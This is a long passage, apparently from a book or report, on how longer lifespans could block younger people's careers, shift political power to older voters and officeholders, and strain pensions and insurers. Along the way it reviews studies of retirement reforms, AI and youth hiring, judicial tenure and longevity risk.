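Whether older workers block younger ones is hard to measure, because firms that keep their older staff may differ in other ways from firms that don't. Italy provided an unusually clean test in December 2011, when the government, during a debt crisis, gave less than a month's notice before raising the retirement age by up to six years for some workers. A firm with three employees about to retire might lose all of them as planned or keep them for years, depending on their birth dates and how long they had paid into the pension system.

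Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2023), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labour Markets*, used official records to compare these workers' colleagues across firms. Where retirements came later, colleagues' careers suffered in a pattern consistent with blocking, but only in firms with few opportunities for promotion. The queue formula predicts this difference, since a firm that creates new senior posts depends less on retirements to free old ones.

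An earlier version of the paper, *Chains of Opportunity Revisited*, describes the sample as small to medium private firms. The effect of any one delayed retirement might be weaker in a large company, where a blocked worker can move to another department.

Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen studied the same reform but examined whom firms employed. Italy's social security agency had calculated how many workers at each firm could no longer retire. The first version of their study concluded that firms with more of these workers "significantly reduced youth hirings". Cahill, an economist at Boston College, quoted this conclusion and warned that readers could easily misuse it to argue that older workers should step aside.

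In the published version, *In medio stat victus* (roughly, "the loser is in the middle"; 2021), Boeri and colleagues shifted their emphasis, finding that the reform seemed to displace middle-aged workers more than young ones. They tentatively suggest that firms short of cash had to keep paying older workers who were legally difficult to dismiss, and so saved money on others. Firms could perhaps save more on middle-aged workers because a 45-year-old costs more than a beginner.

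The firms most affected were already shrinking before the reform, which limits what we can learn from the study about healthy firms. The number of older workers also rose by less than the number the reform kept from retiring, so some of those workers, or other older colleagues, left anyway.

Kabatek (2022) calls the findings of other studies of the reform "somewhat contradictory". Marco Bertoni and Giorgio Brunello found that young people lost jobs in areas where more older workers had to stay on. Francesca Carta, Francesco D'Amuri and Till von Wachter found the opposite inside firms, where a 10 per cent rise in older workers came with a 1.8 per cent rise in young ones. The evidence that delayed retirements reduced employment among young Italians is therefore weak. The evidence that they delayed promotions in firms with few senior posts is stronger, and the queue arithmetic supports it.

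### The same number of jobs, but worse ones

Older Americans have gradually worked longer, without a sudden reform. The share of people over 65 in the labour force rose from about 12 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 19 per cent in the late 2010s. Mohnen (2025), in *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the US Youth Labor Market*, studied how this affected young people between 1980 and 2017.

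Mohnen compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Two zones may have the same number of older residents, but if those in one are mostly 58 and those in the other mostly 66, more people will retire in the second over the next few years. This age difference comes mainly from how many babies were born in each zone decades earlier, as Mohnen explained in a 2019 draft, so it is unlikely to reflect the current local economy.

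Where fewer people retired, about as many young people had jobs as elsewhere. But fewer of them had high-skill jobs and more had low-skill ones, their wages fell, and they changed jobs less often. Mohnen can only compare places with each other, so the results would not show nationwide effects of later retirement, such as lower taxes to pay for pensions.

Mohnen's findings help explain how studies of firms and studies of countries can both be right. Suppose two firms each plan to hire ten young people. Delayed retirements lead the first to hire only eight, and the second hires twelve because good applicants are easier to find. Comparing the firms shows a gap of four jobs, but together they still hire twenty young people. The two who end up at the second firm instead of the first may still be worse off if it pays less or has fewer senior posts.

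The time available to adjust also matters. Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (2017) point out in *Closing the Retirement Door and the Lump of Labor* that, in standard theory, extra workers push wages down until firms want to employ them all. If wages can't fall quickly, an unexpected rise in the retirement age can cost jobs for a while. Italian firms had less than a month to prepare for such a rise, whereas the fast case would take forty years. That is plenty of time for wages to adjust and firms to expand, but lower wages would not allow a department to have two heads.

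### Why older workers' pay has risen faster

*Countries for Old Men* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2023) finds that the pay gap in favour of older workers grew by 69 per cent in the United States between 1979 and 2018 and by 95 per cent in Italy between 1985 and 2019. If older workers had earned 20 per cent more than younger ones at the start, an increase of 69 per cent would bring the gap to about 34 per cent. The American gap grew even though the share of workers over 55 nearly doubled between 1985 and 2020. A larger supply of older workers would usually lower their pay relative to that of younger workers.

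Bianchi and Paradisi attribute this to blocked careers. Older workers hold more of the best-paid posts and stay in them longer, so younger colleagues spend more years in lower-ranking jobs. If that is right, the gap should have widened most where senior posts were hardest to add, and it did widen more in older, larger and slower-growing firms. Young people also became less likely to work for high-paying firms. Bianchi and Paradisi found little support for other explanations, such as technology that rewards experience, though a study of long trends can't rule them out as firmly as a study of a sudden reform can.

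Late promotion does harm beyond the lost pay. Bianchi and Paradisi (2026) argue that slow early careers make it harder to buy a home or start a family, and leave people with less experience of managing others when they are eventually promoted. Somebody who became head of department at 63 and stayed until 80 would have as many years in the post as today's heads. But people would still want the larger salary at 35, when they have small children and no house, unless medicine also let them have children much later.

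### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Established scientists can hold others back by occupying posts they want, but also in other ways. Since 1994, American universities have not been allowed to make professors retire at 70, and Orley Ashenfelter and David Card found in *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?* (2002) that far fewer retired at 70 or 71 after the change. Ronald Daniels reported in *A generation at risk* (2015) that American researchers with medical degrees received their first major federal grant at 45 on average in 2013, compared with 38 in 1980. Longer training and tougher competition for grants explain much of that delay.

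Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied influence rather than posts in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new theories win because their opponents die. The researchers identified 452 scientists who had died while still active, at an average age of 61, from a group of nearly 13,000 elite American life scientists. They then compared the research areas of each scientist who had died with similar areas where the elite scientist had survived.

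After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the area. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, which made up for the loss within about five years. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars could have used journals or grant committees to block rivals when they died, so outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the star. But fewer outsiders entered areas where the star's close collaborators had influence over journals or grants.

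This is good evidence that a dominant figure's presence discourages new approaches, but it doesn't show that science would be better off if its leading figures died sooner. In an earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that when a star scientist died, collaborators produced 5 to 8 per cent less for years afterwards, adjusted for the quality of their papers. The star's own future discoveries were lost too. A scientist who stayed healthy until 112 might also change her mind or move into a new field. But if she dominated the same field for sixty years instead of thirty, outsiders would get their chance half as often.

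### AI and the first job

Longer lives would mainly hold back people in mid-career, while AI may already be making it harder to start a career. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month through ADP payroll records. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then compared the top two fifths with the rest.

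Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 81 per cent (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

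Employment of the young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because they lost their jobs, and this may be why their pay barely changed relative to other people's. The decline was greatest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. In occupations where people use it to help them do the task themselves, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 gained most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not call this a causal effect. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points. This may overcorrect, because AI could be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Another reason for caution is that a national survey showed a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

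Evidence from other countries is mixed:

- In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The general fall in job advertisements there came mostly from a weak economy.
- In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, or about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed group, as Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported. The gap between the two groups of occupations shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).
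- In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported.

The French study, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Firms are hiring fewer young people, but fewer young people are leaving too. Among people in their twenties, the number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 per cent in the least exposed. People with jobs are keeping them, so fewer jobs open up for those without one, just as fewer senior jobs open up when older workers stay longer.

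Taken together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced openings for beginners in some occupations, though perhaps by much less than 19 per cent. They don't show a general loss of jobs.

### Does AI protect seniority or make it worthless?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, such as rules and procedures, more easily than knowledge that comes from practice. New graduates have mostly the first kind, while department heads have a great deal of the second. A study of 285,000 firms by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, summarised by AI World, found that from early 2023, firms that adopted generative AI hired far fewer junior staff, while the number of senior staff at those firms kept growing.

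Some evidence suggests that AI could reduce the advantage older workers get from experience. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service agents who received an AI assistant. The agents solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, but the least experienced improved by about 30 per cent and the most experienced hardly at all. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so beginners could use their methods without years of practice. Better AI could have the same effect in medicine and law, as there is no good reason to assume that it will remain unable to learn what doctors and lawyers learn from practice.

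But a senior post rewards knowledge and also gives its holder authority. The head of a hospital department decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and who is responsible when a patient dies. If AI made better diagnoses than she did, her experience would lose value, but she would still control the budget and would have fewer reasons to fear a talented junior. AI could therefore reduce the value of seniority in the labour market while leaving people who already hold senior posts secure.

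Longer lives and AI would also reduce the need for beginners. A firm of 1,000 people who work from 25 to 65 must recruit 25 a year to replace those who retire. If they work until 80, it needs about 18. Today, a firm that stops training beginners runs short of experienced staff within a couple of decades. With 55-year careers, the shortage would come later, and the firm might hope that AI would solve the problem by then.

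New organisations offer younger workers the best way round the queue for senior posts, because nobody holds those posts yet. AI makes it cheaper to start one, and Americans are founding businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have fewer and more senior employees than other start-ups. Founding a company may be easier than ever for a 25-year-old with a good idea, but young people who need someone to teach them a profession may struggle more to get hired.

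## Would political power stay with the old?

Young politicians can't create new seats for themselves the way a young doctor who can't get a senior post can open a clinic. Longer lives could keep power with older people because voters would be older, politicians could stay in office longer, and judges or dictators who serve until death would rarely leave. Voters can remove an old politician, but they usually can't remove a judge or a dictator.

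### How old would voters be?

If births are constant and everyone lives exactly the average lifespan, *L*, there are equally many adults of every age from 18 to *L*, so the median adult is (18 + *L*)/2 years old. In the fast case, this age rises from 50 to 65 in forty years.

Older people are also more likely to vote. About half of the youngest adults told the US Census Bureau that they had voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about three quarters of people over 65. The difference is much larger in primaries, where American parties choose their candidates. Primaries effectively decide 90 per cent of seats in the House of Representatives, and older people vote in them at six times the rate of people under 34, according to The New Republic. The table applies these turnout rates to the imaginary country, assuming that turnout rises steadily between the youngest group and 65.

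| | Median adult | Median voter in a general election | Median voter in a primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 53 | 63 |
| Slow case | 55 | 59 | 68 |
| Fast case | 65 | 69 | 78 |

The first row is close to the American figures. The median voter is about 52, and the median primary voter is 65, according to *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'*, an extract from the 2026 book *Gerontocracy in America* by Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale.

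In the fast case, people over 65 would cast 55 per cent of the votes in a general election, up from 30 per cent. If the pension age were still 65, pensioners could outvote everybody else. Low fertility would make the electorate older still. With 1.5 children per woman, the median adult in the fast case would be about 77 after a century.

But these voters would also have more years left to live. The median adult has 32 years left now, and would have 47 in the fast case. Moyn argues that societies run by the old let long-term problems get worse because people near death prefer to put off dealing with them. A 65-year-old who expects to live to 112 has more reason to worry about the climate or the national debt than a 50-year-old does today.

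### Do older people vote for their own age group?

Moyn also writes that voters who have finished raising children prefer lower taxes to decent schools. The best-known evidence for this is James Poterba's *Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (1997), which compared American states between 1960 and 1990. States spent less per child when the share of older residents grew, especially if the older residents and the children were mostly of different races.

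Later studies found a weaker effect. Amy Harris, William Evans and Robert Schwab looked at individual school districts in *Education Spending in an Aging America* (2001) and found that older residents reduced school spending only modestly. Neither study fully accounts for the possibility that families leave places with poor schools, which makes those places older. David Figlio and Deborah Fletcher avoided this problem in *Suburbanization, Demographic Change and the Consequences for School Finance* (2012) by studying suburbs built after the Second World War, whose first residents grew old together. These suburbs did spend less on schools as they aged, but mainly in metropolitan areas where children were much more likely than old people to be non-white. Older voters' support for school spending seems to depend heavily on whether they see the children as part of their own community.

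Family ties matter too. In *Age-based self-interest, intergenerational solidarity and the welfare state* (2010), Achim Goerres and Markus Tepe found that older people's support for public childcare in twelve rich countries depended partly on their relationships with their own children, not only on what they stood to gain. In the fast case, the widow would have a grandchild and probably a great-grandchild to think about when she voted.

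Some older people also support schools because good schools make their homes more valuable. In *Why Do Households Without Children Support Local Public Schools?* (2009), Christian Hilber and Christopher Mayer found that American districts with little land left to build on spend more per pupil. The link was stronger where more of the residents were old.

Self-interest is easier to see in votes on pensions. In March 2024, 58 per cent of Swiss voters approved an extra monthly pension payment each year, and surveys found far more support among pensioners than among young adults. On the same day, three quarters of voters rejected a higher retirement age, so many people of working age must have voted against it. The second result fits the American political writer Richard Hanania's argument that self-interest predicts political views poorly. He thinks policies that favour the old survive because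 people of every age dislike taking away what somebody already has.

Party loyalty usually affects how people vote more than age does. In the 2024 American presidential election, exit polls showed that voters over 65 split almost evenly between the two candidates, while more than nine in ten Democrats and Republicans supported their own party's candidate. An older electorate would probably defend pensions more firmly but would still disagree about most other things.

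### Politicians who stay longer

In January 2025 the median age was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025). The medians for newly elected members were lower, at 50.2 in the House and 53.9 in the Senate. The oldest member, Senator Charles Grassley, is 92 or 93 and first won a seat in Congress in 1974.

The November 2026 elections show how slowly a legislature gets younger. *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (Green and Hunter, 2026) reported that the Senate will have 21 new members out of 100, its largest intake since 1946. Yet the new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the last one was at its start, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). The 79 returning senators will be two years older,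 which alone adds about 1.6 years to the average.

Few members of Congress die in office. Six died during the latest Congress, the most in nearly twenty years according to Green and Hunter. Far more, 110 representatives and 19 senators, retired, lost or ran for another office, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). Longer lives would therefore affect Congress mainly by keeping members well enough to run again. They have good reason to run, because committee chairs and party leadership posts tend to go to those who have served longest, as the political scientist James Curry explained in Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026).

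Voters complain about older politicians more than they vote them out. In a CNN poll in July 2026, nearly six in ten Americans said it was a major problem that a quarter of Congress was over 70. Curry told Roll Call that people say they don't want older members but usually re-elect them. But voters can change their minds. In 2026, seven House Democrats lost primaries, nearly all to younger challengers, even though primary voters are so old.

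An old population doesn't have to elect old politicians. The median age is about 46 in Germany and 39 in the United States, but members of the German parliament are about 47 on average, a decade younger than members of the US House of Representatives. In Britain, the average age in the elected House of Commons has stayed at around 50 since 1979. The average is about 70 in the House of Lords, where most members sit for life. Party rules and terms of office make a large difference to how old politicians are.

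Politicians' ages do affect policy, but the effect seems limited. Curry found that older members of Congress spend more time on less prominent issues that affect the old, whatever their districts are like. Younger members pay more attention to issues such as childcare. *Old and Young Politicians* (Alberto Alesina, Traviss Cassidy and Ugo Troiano, 2019) compared Italian towns where a younger candidate for mayor had narrowly beaten an older one with towns where the older candidate had narrowly won. Younger mayors raised spending more just before elections, probably because they had longer careers ahead of them and wanted to win. If that is the reason, a healthy 75-year-old mayor who expected another thirty years in politics might do the same.

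### How often would a Supreme Court seat become vacant?

Justices of the US Supreme Court serve until they resign or die. Calabresi and Lindgren (2006), in *Term Limits for the Supreme Court*, found that justices who left between 1789 and 1970 had served an average of 14.9 years, compared with 26.1 years for those who left between 1971 and early 2006. The average age at leaving rose from 68.3 to 78.7, and the average gap between vacancies grew from 1.9 to 3.1 years.

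If justices on a nine-seat court serve for *T* years, a vacancy comes up every *T*/9 years on average. In the fast case, a justice appointed at 50 could serve for 60 years. The last column of the table assumes that vacancies occur at random.

| Average service | A seat becomes vacant every | Appointments per four-year presidential term | Chance of no appointment in a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 | 9% |
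| 26 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 | 25% |
| 60 years | 6.7 years | 0.6 | 55% |

Vacancies would be even rarer during the transition. If the age at which justices leave rose by three quarters of a year each year, a court with 26-year terms would have one vacancy about every twelve years. The Supreme Court has already gone nearly that long without a vacancy, between 1994 and 2005. In the no-ageing case, the average gap would be 111 years if no justice ever resigned.

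If justices served much longer, a president's influence on the Supreme Court would depend mostly on luck. Calabresi and Lindgren argue that this weakens democratic control of the court and makes appointments more bitterly contested, because so much depends on each one. They also describe justices who stayed after their minds had failed. Medicine that kept the mind healthy would solve that problem, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to retire.

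David Stras and Ryan Scott dispute how much Supreme Court justices' tenure has grown. They think Calabresi and Lindgren chose thirty-year periods that exaggerate a slow and steady rise, according to SCOTUSblog's *Life Tenure, Term Limits, and Supreme Court Justices*. If justices are grouped by when they joined the court instead of when they left, those appointed between 1810 and 1840 served longer than recent ones.

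Calabresi and Lindgren's figures partly support this criticism. Justices who left between 1821 and 1850 served 20.8 years on average, while those who left between 1941 and 1970 served only 12.2, even though people were living much longer by then. Lifespan is evidently only one influence on when justices leave. But the recent increase doesn't depend on exactly where the periods are divided. When Calabresi and Lindgren moved three justices who left in the early 1970s into the earlier period, the average was still 15 years for that period and 25.1 for the later one. Hilbink (2024), in *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity*, puts the average since 1993 at 28 years, more than twice that of most comparable countries.

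SCOTUSblog's article argues that slow turnover keeps the law stable and that judges with no later career to think about are more independent. These are good reasons to let a judge serve for fifteen or twenty years, but they hardly require sixty. Most democracies avoid such long tenures because their top judges serve fixed terms or must retire at a set age.

### What changes when an autocrat dies?

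Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. Voters and coup plotters often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a new leader takes over may have nothing to do with the leader. The timing of natural and accidental deaths doesn't depend on the economy, so if growth shifts unusually sharply after them, the change of leader probably caused the difference.

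Jones and Olken found that growth changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. The effect seemed largest where the autocrat had faced no parties or legislature. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16 per cent richer or poorer after a decade. Monetary policy also changed, but the evidence on trade and government spending was unclear.

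If autocrats lived thirty years longer, people under a good one would benefit, because the successor might be worse, but people under a bad one would lose their most reliable hope of change. For personalist rulers who have lasted twenty years, as Vladimir Putin has, death in office becomes the most common way to leave power, according to an interview in Meduza (2023). By then they have usually got rid of their rivals and protected themselves against coups.

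In September 2025, a microphone in Beijing picked up Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the chance of people living to 150 this century. In the fast case, a man born in 1952, as Putin was, would live until 2058.

When a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after coups, civil wars and other exits (ScienceBlog, *When dictators die, stability reigns*). Frantz explains that the people around a dead dictator badly want to carry on as before. Successful assassinations of autocrats, by contrast, have on average led to lasting moves towards democracy, Benjamin Jones told the Kellogg School of Management in 2008.

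But a one-year count can miss slower changes. Spain held free elections in June 1977, nineteen months after Francisco Franco died. In China, the Communist Party stayed in power after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, but within a few years it began to dismantle collective farming and allow private business. Longer-lived dictators might therefore have little effect on how many dictatorships fall but greatly reduce how often the surviving ones change policy.

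The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has less reason to loot the country, because he can tax its growth later. That gives some reason for optimism about longer-lived rulers. But a long horizon helps only if the ruler also feels secure, and rivals who can no longer wait for him to die have more reason to plot against him.

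### Is the divide about age or class?

Moyn argues that complaints about old politicians miss the larger problem, because the age of politicians may not matter if voters and the rich are old. In *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential*, published in the New York Times, he wrote that Americans under 40 held 5 per cent of the country's wealth in 2019, while those over 54, a group of the same size, held 72 per cent. He also blames the end of mandatory retirement, which let older people keep the best jobs, and property tax rules that reward them for staying in large homes. He thinks this is an unplanned by-product of the understandable wish to go on living.

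Karen Breslau, who edits a magazine from the Stanford Center on Longevity, objected to what she called "generational shaming and blaming". She would rather the generations worked together than competed, and pointed out that many older people are poor, ill or lonely. She agreed with Moyn that people over 60 hold a disproportionate share of wealth, so her objection is mostly to his blaming them for it.

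The review in The New Republic makes a stronger argument, which is that class divides Americans more than age does. The richest fifth of older households hold nearly 90 per cent of older households' wealth, making them on average about 36 times as wealthy as the other four fifths. By Moyn's figures, people over 54 are on average about 14 times as wealthy as people under 40. Political donations are even more unequal. The country's 61 million older people provide about half of federal campaign contributions, while just over 900 billionaires provide nearly 20 per cent, or roughly 27,000 times as much per person.

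Washington Monthly (2026) complained that Moyn doesn't make clear whether age adds to class and race as a source of advantage or has replaced them. In *Age and the Lure of Class Reductionism*, Moyn replied that all three work together. He argued that poor old people don't disprove the advantages of age, just as poor white people don't disprove those of race. Wealth also doesn't build up through the passage of time alone, since it depends on laws about tax, property and pay.

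That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that age matters as much as class, and the figures suggest that age currently matters less. Hanania, writing from the right, also points out that Moyn calls the old too wealthy but wants to expand their pensions and health care. Moyn answers that many people cling to their houses and savings because they fear the cost of long-term care.

Longer lives would strengthen Moyn's argument in one respect. The historian James Chappel, one of his critics, points out that age differs from race and sex because most people will be old one day. If each generation waits its turn and then gets the same benefits, the arrangement is not obviously unfair. During a fast transition to longer lives, though, people already old or middle-aged would keep their advantages decades longer than their predecessors did, and the young would wait decades longer to get them.

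### Would younger brains mean more open minds?

Supporters of life extension reply that rejuvenated people might not think like old people today. In Gizmodo's *Will Old People Take Over the World?*, the sociologist James Hughes argued that treatments to regenerate the brain would make older people as mentally flexible as the young. He also denied that ageing makes people more conservative. Older people, he said, have already changed their views on the rights of women and minorities.

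He is largely right about the last point. *Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?* (2020), by Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing, followed Americans for decades and found that most people's politics changed little. Among those who did change, more moved from liberal to conservative than the other way.

Older people can also change their minds when society does. In *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012), Dawn Baunach found that about two thirds of the growth in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their views, and about a third from younger cohorts replacing older ones, so most of the change would have happened even if nobody had died in those years.

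This may be an unusual case. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined a wide range of opinions and found that adults who change an answer usually return to their old one. Public opinion on most subjects would therefore probably change more slowly if people lived longer.

Nobody has tested whether a younger brain would make people easier to persuade, but there is some evidence about when political loyalties form. For *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions* (1999), David Sears and Carolyn Funk followed a group of gifted Californians from about age 30 in 1940 until their late sixties. Most kept the same party loyalties throughout. Their views had largely settled while their brains were still young, so making an old brain young again might keep a voter or a judge sharp without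 making either much easier to persuade.

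## Which transitions look stable, and which do not?

When fewer homes, estates and posts reach younger people, builders put up more homes, workers retire later, and parents give money away sooner. A transition to longer lives is stable if such responses reduce the initial shortfall, and unstable if they increase it.

Suppose each change sets off a response equal to a fraction *f* of it, and each response does the same. A shock of 100 then has a total effect of 100/(1 − *f*). The total is 67 if the responses undo half of each change (*f* = −0.5) and 200 if they add half again (*f* = 0.5). If *f* reaches 1, the effect keeps growing until something else stops it. A transition that is unstable in this sense can still settle down, but at a worse level than the first shock alone would produce.

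Nobody seems to have tested a model that includes all of these responses. The classification below is an inference from separate studies of housing, pensions, careers and voting, and it is less certain than they are.

### When people outlive their pensions

A pension is a promise to pay somebody until they die, so its cost depends on a date that nobody knows. If it pays 20,000 a year from the age of 65 for *n* years, and savings earn a real interest rate *i*, the money needed at 65 is

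20,000 × (1 − (1 + *i*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)/*i*.

| Pensioner dies at | Cost at 0% interest | At 2% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 340,000 | 286,000 | 243,000 |
| 92 (slow case) | 540,000 | 414,000 | 327,000 |
| 112 (fast case) | 940,000 | 606,000 | 421,000 |
| No typical age (no-ageing case) | 20 million | 951,000 | 487,000 |

At 2 per cent interest, a fund that set aside 286,000 for a woman who lived to 112 would have spent it all by the time she was 82, and would still owe her thirty years of payments. To make the money last, it could have paid her only about 9,400 a year.

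Forecasters have made smaller mistakes of this kind before. In a chapter of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012) reported that twenty-year forecasts of life expectancy in five rich countries were three years too low on average, apparently because forecasters kept assuming that the gains would slow. Another three-year error would cost advanced economies about half of their 2010 GDP in extra living expenses for the old by 2050. American company pension funds would owe about 9 per cent more, or 3 per cent for each extra year. In 2007 many of these funds were still using a table of death rates from 1983.

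In *Artificial intelligence and pensions* (2025), the consultancy WTW estimated how much more pension funds would owe if Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade came true. Under the standard British model, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old rises from about 23 years to about 30 over the next hundred years. If all of that gain came within ten years, a typical pension fund would owe about 25 per cent more. WTW thought a gain of a couple of years was more plausible, which would add about 10 per cent. By its rough estimates, a drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease altogether would add only three months to average life expectancy, and doubling the effectiveness of cancer treatment would add six.

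These figures are useful for the slow case but not the fast one. The "century" in WTW's calculation adds seven years because the standard model extends past trends, whereas the fast case adds thirty.

Insurers that sell annuities hold spare capital in case their customers live longer than expected. European rules, set out in EIOPA's *Longevity risk sub-module*, require enough to cover an immediate and permanent 20 per cent fall in death rates. By the rule that halving death rates adds eight years of life, such a fall would add about 2.6 years. Insurers also allow for some fall in death rates when they set prices, so they could probably cope with the slow case. In the fast case, the required capital would cover less than a tenth of the gain in lifespan.

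British regulators have tested life insurers against a much smaller unexpected rise in lifespans. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Life Insurance Stress Test 2022* (2022) combined a market crash with a 7.5 per cent fall in death rates, which adds less than a year of life. *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback* (Gerken, 2023) reports that the crash reduced the insurers' spare capital from £34.2 billion to £18.4 billion, and that the longer lives reduced it further to £12.3 billion. Two of the 16 insurers ended up with less capital than the rules require. According to Reuters' *UK life insurers show resilience in Bank of England stress test* (2025), all 11 insurers in the next test stayed above the minimum, but that test simulated a deep recession.

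Pension funds can pay an insurer or bank to take on the risk that members live longer than expected. In a longevity swap, the fund makes fixed payments, and the insurer or bank covers the pensions for as long as the members live. These swaps reached a record of almost £26 billion in Britain in 2025, according to Pensions Age's *Pension schemes set to face life expectancy ‘inflexion point’*. The Spectator reported that insurers also took over pensions outright in deals worth nearly £40 billion, covering some 330,000 people. Claire Altman of the insurer Standard Life told the magazine that "the risk is managed" even for dramatic gains in life expectancy.

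In a Standard Life survey, 88 per cent of the trustees who run the funds had not assessed how new treatments could affect what their funds owe, according to Actuarial Post's *Health innovations may trigger longevity challenge*. Standard Life is paid to take on such risks, so it has an interest in making trustees worry, but the figure is high enough to matter even if exaggerated.

Someone still bears the risk after it is passed on. Life insurers gain when customers live longer, because they collect premiums for longer and pay out later, but these gains can offset only part of the losses on pensions. Project Syndicate's *Live Long and Prosper* points out that nobody would agree to take on the risk if longer lives hurt everybody in the same way. Much of the cost would probably fall on governments, which Oppers and colleagues call the "holder of last resort". Governments pay state pensions, support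 people who run out of savings, and may have to rescue failed funds.

### A flat in Arles

In 1965 Jeanne Calment, a 90-year-old widow in Arles, France, sold her flat to André-François Raffray, a 47-year-old lawyer. Under a type of sale common in France, he agreed to pay her 2,500 francs a month and let her live there until she died. Raffray died in 1995, and his family had to keep paying until Calment died in August 1997 at the age of 122, according to Guinness World Records' *Oldest ever person's genius deal with lawyer meant she got paid*.

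By that account, the payments came to more than twice the flat's value. Deseret News' *Death makes lawyer loser in home deal* (1995) puts them at three times its value, which would mean Raffray had paid the full price within about ten years, when Calment was 100. A Russian mathematician has since claimed that the woman who died in 1997 was really Calment's daughter. The University of Montpellier notes that the demographer Jean-Marie Robine, who met her several times, had already published evidence for her age.

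Raffray took the same risk as a pension fund, because he had promised an income for life at a price based on ordinary death rates. He was also like a younger person waiting for a home. Calment kept both the flat and the income, and he never moved in.

An insurer with 100,000 customers can survive a few who live as long as Jeanne Calment, because other customers die early. But if a drug lets all 100,000 live longer, the insurer doesn't save the money from early deaths that would have covered payments to the longest-lived.

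This has already happened in one small market. In the 1980s, companies began buying life insurance policies from people dying of AIDS. The patient got cash at once, and the buyer paid the premiums and collected the insurance money after the death. Virginia later required buyers to pay at least 80 per cent of the policy's value to patients with less than six months to live, and 60 per cent to those with up to two years. Effective HIV drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, and many of the patients recovered and kept the cash. The buyers had to go on paying premiums for people who might live for decades. Oppers and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the buyers lost 20 per cent or more, and the market quickly disappeared.

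A government can respond by breaking its promise. In the late eighteenth century, France borrowed by selling annuities on the life of anyone the buyer chose, at the same price whatever that person's age. *The Case of the Undying Debt* (Velde, 2009) describes how Genevan bankers therefore bought annuities on the lives of healthy young girls who had survived the dangerous diseases of childhood. They spread the risk over groups of about thirty girls. By 1789, a significant part of the French debt depended on the lives of "thirty heads", according to Lapham's Quarterly.

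France's revolutionary government reduced the payments on younger lives to what it considered a fair rate, and a later government cut the whole national debt by two thirds. A modern government that owed pensions worth twice what it had planned would be similarly tempted to cut them. But the foreign bankers had no vote, while people over 65 would cast more than half the votes in the fast case, so cutting other spending or raising taxes on workers might be easier than cutting pensions.

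### How the responses could make matters worse

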